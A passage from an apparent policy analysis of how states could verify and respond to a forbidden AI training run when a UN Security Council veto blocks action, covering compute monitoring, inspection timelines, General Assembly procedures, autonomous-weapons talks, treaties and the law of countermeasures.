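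The new team's weakness is its membership. The old panel's eight experts included one from Russia and one from China, so its findings were hard to dismiss as American propaganda. The new team consists entirely of the United States and its partners. This probably matters little to a Japanese bank deciding which companies to avoid, but it matters a good deal if the aim is to persuade China, or a government that distrusts both sides, that an AI programme has broken a rule.

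### The failed intelligence on Iraq

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to rebuild its nuclear programme. He described mobile laboratories for making biological agents. Nearly all the reporting on these came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had told his story to German intelligence while seeking asylum. He later admitted he had made it up. Powell also spoke of aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. American analysts took them for parts of uranium centrifuges, but the IAEA thought they were for rockets.

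Inspectors had access to Iraq in the months before the 2003 invasion. They had returned in November 2002 after an absence of almost four years, and had carried out hundreds of inspections. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The American-led invasion, which its supporters justified by earlier Council resolutions, began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had given up its nuclear programme in 1991.

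Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, so American and British analysts tended to read ambiguous evidence as more concealment. Iraq did buy the tubes, which had more than one use, but the analysts got the use wrong. This is a serious worry for AI because the chips that train a dangerous model also run chatbots, so a coalition could be right about every purchase and still be wrong about the programme.

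The OPCW team's methods offer some protection against this kind of mistake. The team published its reasoning, used laboratories and outside experts who had not worked on the incident before, and tested the accused government's explanations. Intelligence services find such openness difficult because publishing evidence can expose a source. Under the book's draft, governments would give the agency secret material in confidence. The council could then compare reports from several countries, although other governments would still have to trust its account of them.

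### What outsiders can observe of a training run

A coalition would have to combine several kinds of evidence. Scher and colleagues list supply-chain records, power consumption, open sources, inspections and whistleblowers among the ways to find AI chips. Much of the detailed work comes from researchers at MIRI, who want a treaty. There seems to be no public test of these methods against a government determined to hide a large training run.

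Chip purchases are a good place to start because a few companies dominate the industry. According to the notes to the book's draft, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Sales records can therefore give a rough idea of how much computing capacity a country could have, but they miss smuggled chips and don't show how buyers use the rest.

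Satellite imagery and power use can help locate the chips once they are running. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling, and its buildings and electrical equipment are visible from space. According to the book's draft, a cluster above this size is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one of about 10,000 chips. The draft describes detection as uncertain at about 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult below 100.

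In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more doubtful about looking for secret data centres and prefer to track the chips. One reason is distributed training, in which separate sites work on the same model. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would together match the capacity of the example cluster, but each would be only half the size that, according to the draft, intelligence services can probably find.

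Finding a data centre also doesn't show whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers, which is called inference. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell the two apart from power readings if a capable government tried to hide the difference. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. But they would have to get inside the data centre to install and check the limits.

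Whistleblowers can reveal the purpose of a run, its planned size and who ordered it, which a satellite cannot. The book's draft would require parties to offer them and their families asylum, and would void any non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from reporting a breach. It puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work, so even a secret project might have many people who could expose it. But an offer of asylum also gives people a reason to invent a story, as Curveball did. A coalition should seek chip serial numbers, internal records or a second witness before it relies on such an account.

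Physical inspection can provide the best evidence. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and compare the operator's records with what the machines have done. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator registers all its work and the inspectors rerun samples in a data centre that both sides trust. If the inspectors can account for enough of the chips' time, too little remains for a forbidden run. The trusted data centres would have to be developed first, and the method fails if the operator has chips the inspectors have not found.

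### Inspection deadlines and the length of a run

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40 per cent of this, the cluster's speed is

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

At this speed, the example run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI drafts, takes about 7 hours. The chip's maximum speed doubles at 8-bit precision, so a developer who could train that way might finish in roughly half the time.

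The table compares these figures with the deadlines in the book's draft and the time that earlier investigators needed.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Run of 10^24 FLOP on the example cluster | 7 hours |
| Accused state acknowledges a complaint | Up to 36 hours |
| Accused state explains itself | Up to 5 days from the complaint |
| Council talks before a vote, if it cannot agree | 24 hours |
| State opens the site after the call for an inspection | Up to 24 hours |
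| Run of 10^26 FLOP on the example cluster | 29 days |
| North Korea monitoring team, from formation to first report | 7 months |
| OPCW team, from starting work to first report | 10 months |
| OPCW team, Kafr Zeita investigation | About 21 months |

Inspectors would get access about a week after a complaint, so someone would have to complain by about day 22 for them to reach the example cluster before the run ends. They would then need time to work out what the chips had been doing, and the draft sets no deadline for a finding.

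The proposal takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention gives an accused state ten days to answer a request for clarification, but according to the proposal, even five may be too long for AI. A party can ask for an inspection on the basis of "credible information", but the agency may carry out no more than 20 a year in any one country unless the council raises the number. While the inspectors wait for access, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This would make it hard to drive away with the chips, but it would do little to stop an operator from deleting logs or sending a copy of the model over the network.

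The complaint procedure is too slow to stop a run of 10^24 FLOP, because the cluster could complete five such runs in succession before the accused state had to acknowledge the complaint. The draft therefore relies mainly on continuous monitoring of every declared cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. If the agency cannot tell whether the chips are doing something forbidden, the operator must switch them off.

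Even inspectors permanently on site need very good records to verify a low limit. Over 90 days the cluster has 216 million chip-hours available, and at the speed above a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 70 million. Inspectors can rule out such a run by showing that a little over two-thirds of the chip-hours went to permitted work. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses only 0.7 million, so to rule it out they would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the chip-hours.

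The historical bodies were far slower. In the time the OPCW's team spent on Kafr Zeita, the cluster could have completed about twenty runs of 10^26 FLOP. Syria's refusal to cooperate caused some of the delay, and the investigators were reconstructing attacks from years earlier. A standing AI team with analysts and satellite images ready would surely be quicker. But a coalition that starts to organise only after a veto, as the eleven states did over North Korea, will probably produce its evidence after the run has ended. That evidence could support penalties or an effort to control the finished model.

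### Acting on the build-up of chips

A coalition would have much more time if it acted while the state was collecting the chips. A frontier data centre takes months to build, and inspectors can count the chips that remain there, whereas the operations in a training run leave only the records the developer keeps.

A treaty can make the build-up itself a breach for the states that join it. Under the book's version, a party must declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is more than 6,000 times the threshold. The coalition would only have to prove that the chips were there and that the state had not declared them.

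This works less well against a cluster that the state has declared. Its owner can lawfully run existing models there, then switch to training without buying more chips. The other parties then get no warning from a build-up of chips, so they depend on the monitoring inside the data centre.

A state that has not joined the treaty breaks no rule by having the chips, and a large cluster is weak evidence of a plan to train a dangerous model, since most owners of large clusters have ordinary commercial reasons. The coalition would be judging what the state might do, much as American analysts did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. It may not need much proof to stop selling chips, because a supplier can usually refuse a sale without accusing anyone of a breach, and can resume sales if the suspicion proves wrong. An error would be far more serious if the coalition destroyed the cluster.

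A permanent member that makes its own chips would be the hardest to monitor, because foreign sales records would show little and the coalition would have to estimate output from the factories' equipment and imported materials. The book's draft would put inspectors in the factories and halt production wherever they could not track the chips, but only in countries that had joined.

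## Taking the matter to the General Assembly, a regional body or a new treaty

When the Security Council is blocked, a coalition with evidence of a dangerous training run can ask the UN General Assembly for a vote, work through a regional organisation, or write a treaty with whichever states are willing. A Security Council veto cannot stop an Assembly vote or a new treaty, but it can block the authorisation a regional organisation needs for enforcement action. Some of these forums also have vetoes of their own. The coalition loses the Council's power to give orders, because an unwilling state can generally ignore the result unless it has agreed in advance to obey.

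### The Uniting for Peace procedure

In June 1950 the Security Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel an invasion from the North. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this, but its delegate was boycotting the Council because Taiwan's government held China's seat. He returned in August, and the other members could expect no more resolutions of that kind. In November the UN General Assembly (1950) adopted a procedure called Uniting for Peace for cases where disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The vote was 52 to 5, as the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) records. It works like this:

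1. The permanent members disagree and the Council fails to act, although there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. If the Assembly is not sitting, either the Council or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session, which can meet within 24 hours. In 1950 this took seven votes in a Council of eleven. It now takes nine of fifteen, and no state can veto the call because the vote is procedural. A majority of UN members is 97 of 193.
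3. The Assembly debates the matter and votes. Under Article 18 of the Charter, a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so if 40 members abstained and everyone else voted, 102 votes would be enough.
4. The Assembly recommends "collective measures" to UN members. These can include armed force, but only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

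A large training run that has harmed nobody could at most be a threat to the peace. Under the procedure, the Assembly could recommend a trade embargo in response but not an attack, because it can recommend force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If an AI weapon had already been used against another state, that could count as one of these, and the Assembly could then recommend force.

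The Assembly can only make a recommendation here because the Charter gives it no power to command states on matters of peace and security. UN members have promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but not the Assembly's, and the Assembly's 1950 vote could not enlarge its own powers. Members can ignore its recommendations without legal consequences (Gulf Today, 2023). The Assembly does make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as the budget, and it can set up investigative bodies, as it did for Syria.

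The Charter also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. Uniting for Peace avoids this restriction by treating a Council blocked by a veto as one that has stopped doing its job. The International Court of Justice later accepted, in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, that both bodies often deal with the same matter at the same time.

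An emergency session of the General Assembly is faster than most procedures a coalition might use. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Two days later the Council called an emergency session, with Russia voting against, and the Assembly adopted its resolution on 2 March. An equally quick vote on the 29-day example run could come before the run ended.

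### The Certain Expenses opinion

The Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping forces in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. The Soviet Union argued that the General Assembly had no authority to create the force in Egypt, since only the Security Council could deploy troops. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice, and in *Certain Expenses* (1962) the judges found by nine votes to five that these were ordinary UN expenses, which members had to share.

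The judges reasoned that the Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which leaves some for the Assembly. Article 11 was harder to reconcile with this view, because it requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary. The judges read "action" as coercive action. The Assembly could therefore organise a peacekeeping force with the consent of the states concerned, but only the Council could order enforcement against a state that objected.

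Egypt had consented to the General Assembly's peacekeeping force on its territory. When it withdrew its consent in 1967, the force left, and war with Israel followed within weeks. An Assembly mission to inspect a data centre would also need the government's consent to enter, and would have to leave if the government withdrew it.

Even the limited power the judges recognised was hard to enforce against great powers. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay. Under the Charter's rule on arrears, they should eventually have lost their votes in the Assembly, but the United States gave up trying to apply the rule in 1965.

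### What Assembly recommendations have achieved

After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution calling for their withdrawal. In February 1951 the General Assembly found that China had engaged in aggression, and in May it recommended that states stop sending arms, oil and strategic materials to China and North Korea. The United States and its allies applied the embargo, but the Soviet Union kept supplying both countries, and the war lasted until 1953. The embargo recommendation is probably the closest precedent for an Assembly vote on AI chips. Such a vote would give willing suppliers a common position and make it somewhat easier politically for them to stop selling, but states friendly to the target could continue.

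The Suez crisis of 1956 turned out much better. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Britain and France vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for an end to the fighting. The Council then called the Assembly's first emergency special session by seven votes to two, with Britain and France opposed. Within days the Assembly had demanded a ceasefire and begun to set up a peacekeeping force. British and French troops had left by the end of the year, and Israel withdrew the following March.

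During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain faced financial pressure as well as the Assembly's vote. It was running short of foreign currency, and the United States refused to support the pound until British troops left Egypt. That November the Assembly also called on the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, where its troops were crushing an uprising. No state had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union, and the troops stayed. The Assembly used the same procedure in both crises, so the outcomes probably differed because of what a powerful state was prepared to do to back up the vote.

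The case of Ukraine looks more like that of Hungary. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly voted by 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw its forces, but Russia did not. In April the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, which it had the power to do, and in November it recommended a register of the damage, which the Council of Europe later set up. Governments that imposed sanctions on Russia did so under their own laws, and many states that had condemned the invasion imposed none. In February 2025 a resolution backed by Ukraine received only 93 votes in favour, and the United States voted against it.

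The war in Gaza may be a useful precedent for a coalition trying to stop an AI programme in a country that a permanent member of the Security Council protects. On 8 December 2023 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution demanding a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas. Four days later the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10. The United States kept supplying arms to Israel, and the fighting continued for more than a year.

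States can pass General Assembly resolutions on AI over the objections of the powers concerned. In 2025 the Assembly demanded continued human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The resolution passed with 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions, far above the two-thirds majority it needed. But the opponents included six nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), all of which can run their systems as they did before.

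### The debate that follows a veto

Since April 2022 the Assembly has held a debate after every veto, unless it was already holding an emergency session on the same situation. The Assembly's president must call the meeting within ten working days of the veto. The Assembly also invites the Council to send a report, and any permanent member that cast a veto goes to the front of the speakers' list. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, which the Assembly adopted without a vote.

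Nobody has to propose a resolution at this meeting, and the debate cannot overturn the veto. The first such debate took place in June 2022, after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. The Assembly held another in April 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored existing sanctions on North Korea, but the panel still shut down.

The rule makes a permanent member defend its vote in front of every other government. This might embarrass a state that was shielding an ally's data centre, particularly if inspectors or whistleblowers had already produced evidence. But ten working days can take up almost half of the example run, so a coalition in a hurry would do better to request an emergency session immediately.

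### Whether an Assembly vote can make force lawful

Some lawyers argue that the Assembly can recommend force when a veto stops the Council from authorising it. The Council's resolution on Korea in June 1950 was only a recommendation, yet most states accepted it as enough to justify a war under the UN flag. If a recommendation was enough then, it is not obvious why it must come from the Council. In October 1950 the Assembly recommended steps to secure stability throughout Korea, and the American-led command treated this as support for sending its troops into the North. These lawyers can also point to Uniting for Peace, which mentions armed force, and to the judges' finding that the Council's responsibility is not exclusive.

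The opposing argument starts from the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the Charter. The target of an attack has a right not to be attacked, and other states cannot remove that right by voting to recommend force. Most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside even by agreement. Sceptics explain the intervention in Korea as collective self-defence, since the South had suffered an armed attack and other states could have helped it without a vote. *Certain Expenses* also supports the sceptics, because the judges reserved coercive action for the Security Council.

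The sceptics seem to have the stronger case, and their explanation of Korea especially weakens the argument for Assembly-backed force against an AI programme. In the Korean War, the Assembly's best precedent, one side had already invaded the other. When a company trains a model in its own country, there has been no invasion, so an Assembly recommendation to bomb the data centre would have to create a new right to use force. Since Korea, the Assembly does not appear to have asked members to send their own forces against a government.

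An Assembly majority could still help the states that carried out an attack, because other governments might be slower to condemn them or impose sanctions. But this would require two-thirds of the vote, and many governments would worry about which country would be attacked next.

### Regional organisations

The Charter encourages regional organisations to settle local disputes, but Article 53 forbids them to take "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation. A coalition that calls itself a regional body is therefore still subject to the veto, at least if it plans to use force.

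West African states have acted first and received approval later. In August 1990, during Liberia's civil war, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent a Nigerian-led force to the capital, Monrovia, without the Council's authorisation. Five months later the Council's president praised ECOWAS's efforts, and in November 1992 the Council commended ECOWAS in a resolution that also imposed an arms embargo on Liberia.

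Soldiers overthrew Sierra Leone's elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, in May 1997. That October, the Council imposed an embargo on oil and arms and authorised ECOWAS to enforce it, by stopping ships if necessary. The Council did not authorise ECOWAS to remove the junta, but Nigerian-led troops removed it in February 1998, and the Council welcomed the end of military rule.

Later praise may not amount to authorisation. The Council never declared that it had made the interventions lawful, and treating its approval as retroactive authorisation would encourage others to send troops first and hope for approval afterwards. ECOWAS could also argue that it had been invited. Liberia's president, Samuel Doe, had asked for help, although he controlled little more than part of the capital, and Kabbah asked for it from exile.

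The most important condition for an AI case is that no permanent member objected to the ECOWAS interventions. Approval after the event requires a Security Council vote, so a state that vetoes action against a training run can veto the approval too. ECOWAS was also dealing with countries where the government had collapsed or soldiers had just seized power, and most neighbouring states wanted order restored. A government that is firmly in control and wants to keep its data centre is a very different target. The African Union avoids part of this problem because its members consented to intervention beforehand in a treaty.

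Article 53 is a weaker obstacle to economic pressure. In 1960 the Organization of American States broke off diplomatic relations with the Dominican Republic and restricted trade with it after Dominican agents tried to kill Venezuela's president. The Soviet Union proposed that the Security Council approve these measures, which would have implied that they needed approval. The Council only took note of them. Since then, regional bodies have imposed sanctions without seeking the Council's approval.

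Members of a regional body may also have a veto. The European Union, for example, needs the agreement of all its governments to adopt new sanctions. A coalition that turned to the EU to avoid a Russian or Chinese veto in the UN Security Council could be blocked by a single European government with large investments in the target's AI industry.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have spent more than a decade trying to regulate one kind of AI programme, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They have done most of this work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains.

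In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Any one country could therefore block the list of elements, and even an agreed list might never become a treaty. The Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. At the September 2025 session, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft good enough to start negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

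A year later the number had risen to 76, including 70 parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but a majority is of little use because the parties decide by consensus. The experts ended their last session on 5 September 2026 with a non-binding text that every party could accept. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia wanted national guidelines instead of binding international rules.

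The two countries and some others insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch, the experts removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable and traceable. They also limited the text to the law of armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts had covered international law in general. Removing design and development is the most serious of these deletions for anyone who hopes to stop a weapons programme. A treaty based on this text might restrict how an army uses an autonomous weapon but leave its government free to build one, so other states would have no breach to complain about until the weapon was in use.

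The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on one. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

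The talks ended in the early hours of 21 November. Russia had objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent hours that night arguing over a few words (Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The parties agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

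The result goes further than the United States had offered, at least in its timetable. However, the parties have only postponed deciding whether the rules will be binding, and in 2028 one objection will again be enough to prevent a treaty.

The same subject has had overwhelming support every year in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Three of the four votes below took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member.

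| Vote | What the resolution sought | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

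Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has held up as their requests have become more demanding, but the opponents now include the United States. In 2023 the opponents were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records only three votes against the resolution adopted the next year. Five states voted against in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2026 the opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, while China abstained. A resolution can therefore pass by a wide margin without the agreement of the main builders of the technology.

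The majority could also use the Assembly to start negotiations somewhere else. States have negotiated outside the convention before, and Business Standard reports that some observers and former military officials want them to be ready to consider doing so again.

### Treaties made outside a blocked forum

The parties to the same convention tightened its rules on landmines in 1996 but could not agree on a ban. That October, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Only states that supported a ban participated fully in the preparations, and the final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when it did not get them. 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

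Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. When the convention's parties failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. In 2011 the United States and others tried to pass weaker rules under the convention. About fifty countries, mostly supporters of the ban, objected because they feared the weaker rules would make cluster munitions acceptable again. Because the convention's parties decide by consensus, states that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could also veto a weak text in 2028.

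The Assembly itself can call a conference or adopt a treaty text. In 2016 it voted to open negotiations on banning nuclear weapons, a subject on which the Conference on Disarmament had made no progress. The negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Within a week, the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

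Drafters can still put a veto back in by accident or under pressure. India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in 1996, so Australia took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. An AI treaty that required both the United States and China to ratify could be blocked in the same way. It could instead take effect with fewer members, but they would then be limiting themselves while the largest developers carried on.

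None of these treaties binds a state that stays out. Their supporters hope that a ban will make a weapon disreputable, so that even states outside the treaty use it less. There is some evidence for this, though the treaties' effect is hard to separate from other causes. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, but it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the ban. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved. But the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Russia, which joined neither treaty, has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and there is no sign that the ban has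 reduced any arsenal.

Some members have also withdrawn from these treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon that Russia was using. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is in an armed conflict.

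A training limit would probably come under this pressure sooner than the mine ban did. Advanced AI might bring a decisive economic or military advantage, whereas anti-personnel mines are cheap weapons of modest military value. Mine victims are also easy to photograph, while most of the harm that worries supporters of a training limit has not happened yet. If China trained a much larger model outside the treaty, Japan or South Korea might feel much as Finland did about Russian mines. They could not catch up immediately, but they would have a reason to keep data centres ready and to insist on a short notice period for withdrawal.

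Under a treaty among willing states, an unlicensed training run in a member state would still be a breach, and the other parties could respond without waiting for the Security Council. The members' influence over outsiders would come mainly from what they could refuse to sell. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, would therefore be a more valuable member than dozens of countries with no part in making chips, though it cast the only vote against the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

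## Sanctions, countermeasures and cutting off chips

A coalition can refuse to sell chips, lend money or provide services without waiting for an international body to vote. The Dutch government, for example, can stop ASML from shipping a machine by refusing an export licence. Whether a refusal is lawful depends on what the coalition's members have promised the target, and its effect depends largely on what the target still needs to buy.

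### The order of legal tests

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU's diplomatic service wrote a paper for member governments on how they could lawfully respond. The European External Action Service's *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022) divides responses into three kinds, which a coalition can turn into three questions about any measure:

1. Does the measure break a duty that the state taking it owes to the target? If not, it is retorsion and therefore lawful.
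2. If it does break a duty, does the treaty that created the duty contain an exception for this situation?
3. If there is no exception, does the measure qualify as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act taken to make a state stop its own unlawful act?

If neither justification applies, the measure is itself a breach, unless a narrow excuse such as the plea of necessity covers it. The target could respond to a breach with countermeasures of its own.

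Many of the measures a coalition would try first are retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic relations and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. A coalition could also refuse visas to the target's AI researchers. It would not have to give notice or prove that the target had breached an international obligation, and its motive would not matter.

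An embargo that is lawful under customary international law can still breach a treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs, but did violate a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A coalition's lawyers would therefore have to check each member's treaties with the target, including old ones written without AI in mind.

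### The WTO's security exception

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules on goods (the GATT) generally forbid members from banning exports to one another. A chip embargo between members therefore usually needs an exception. Article XXI allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in certain situations, including "war or other emergency in international relations".

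Russia relied on this exception when it blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that only the government using the exception could judge whether it applied, and the United States agreed. In April 2019 a WTO panel rejected this argument, but it found that there was an emergency between Russia and Ukraine and that Russia's measures fell within the exception. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no emergency of this kind.

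Under this test, a chip embargo would be easiest to justify if it were imposed on a military rival during a crisis. It would be harder to justify against a friendly country if the coalition's only complaint was a large training run. The coalition would have to argue that the run itself had created the emergency, and no panel has decided such a case.

Article XXI also covers action a government takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter for keeping the peace. A veto largely removes this option, because a General Assembly recommendation creates no such obligation.

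A coalition that lost at the WTO might face few immediate consequences. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, which defeats much of the purpose of the WTO's negative consensus rule. China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, but no ruling has followed.

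### The conditions for a countermeasure

Suppose the unlicensed run takes place in a state that is party to the treaty, and another party wants to ban that state's airlines even though an aviation agreement gives them landing rights. Unless the agreement has a suitable exception, the ban has to qualify as a countermeasure. Article 22 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, excuses a lawful countermeasure, and Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions. States have never turned the Articles into a treaty, but courts treat much of them as customary law.

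Countermeasures are lawful only if the target has actually broken the law. According to the International Law Commission, a government that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and an honest mistake is no defence. If the suspected training run turned out to be a chatbot service, the state that had banned the target's airlines would itself have broken the law.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the target to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. If necessary to preserve its rights, it can take urgent measures before the announcement, such as temporarily freezing money that the target could otherwise withdraw. This exception would help with a training run that takes only 29 days.

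The response must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights involved. In 1978 arbitrators accepted that the United States could suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles after France refused to let Pan Am change to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The suspension would have cost the French side more than the refusal cost the American side, but the arbitrators also considered the principle at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Hungary was in breach, but the diversion deprived it of its fair share of the river.

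This test is hard to apply to a training run that has not hurt anyone yet. The other parties could say that the breach was very serious because the treaty exists to prevent a catastrophe. The target would reply that those parties had suffered no injury. A court might well accept a ban on flights but reject an attempt to ruin the target's economy.

A countermeasure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state can restore landing rights or unfreeze a bank account, but it cannot restore chips it has destroyed. A measure can still be lawful if some of its side effects are permanent, such as the months a developer loses while waiting for equipment.

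Countermeasures cannot involve force, violate fundamental human rights or remove diplomats' protection. A countermeasure also excuses a breach only towards the state that did wrong. If a coalition member broke a supply agreement with a neighbouring country to stop chips from leaking through that country, the neighbour could still complain.

The injured state must end its countermeasures once the target has complied and made good any harm. It must suspend them if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. The Security Council does not count as such a court, so the injured state can keep its countermeasures in place while the Council is debating the case or is blocked by a veto.

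### Whether uninjured states can join in

These rules are written for a state injured by the breach. Under Article 48, other states can also demand that a breach stop if the duty protects the collective interest of a group they belong to or is owed to the whole international community. Lawyers call duties of the second kind, such as the bans on aggression and genocide, *erga omnes*. But Article 54 refers only to "lawful measures", which leaves open whether uninjured states may take countermeasures.

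The Commission avoided the question because the precedents were few and mostly Western. In 1981, after Poland imposed martial law, the United States and several European countries suspended landing rights for Polish or Soviet airlines without following their aviation treaties. In 1998 Britain wanted to ban Yugoslav flights because of the repression in Kosovo. It first planned to give the 12 months' notice its treaty required, but then imposed the ban immediately, saying that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice on "moral and political grounds". With this explanation, Britain did not clearly claim a legal right that other states could use.

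The European External Action Service argues that the law has since moved in favour of such measures. After Belarus forced a passenger plane to land in May 2021 and arrested a blogger on board, the EU closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines. It banned Russian aircraft in February 2022. The EU's diplomats thought the Russian ban could be justified only as a countermeasure by uninjured states, because Russia had wronged Ukraine rather than EU states and the international aviation convention contained no clear exception for the ban.

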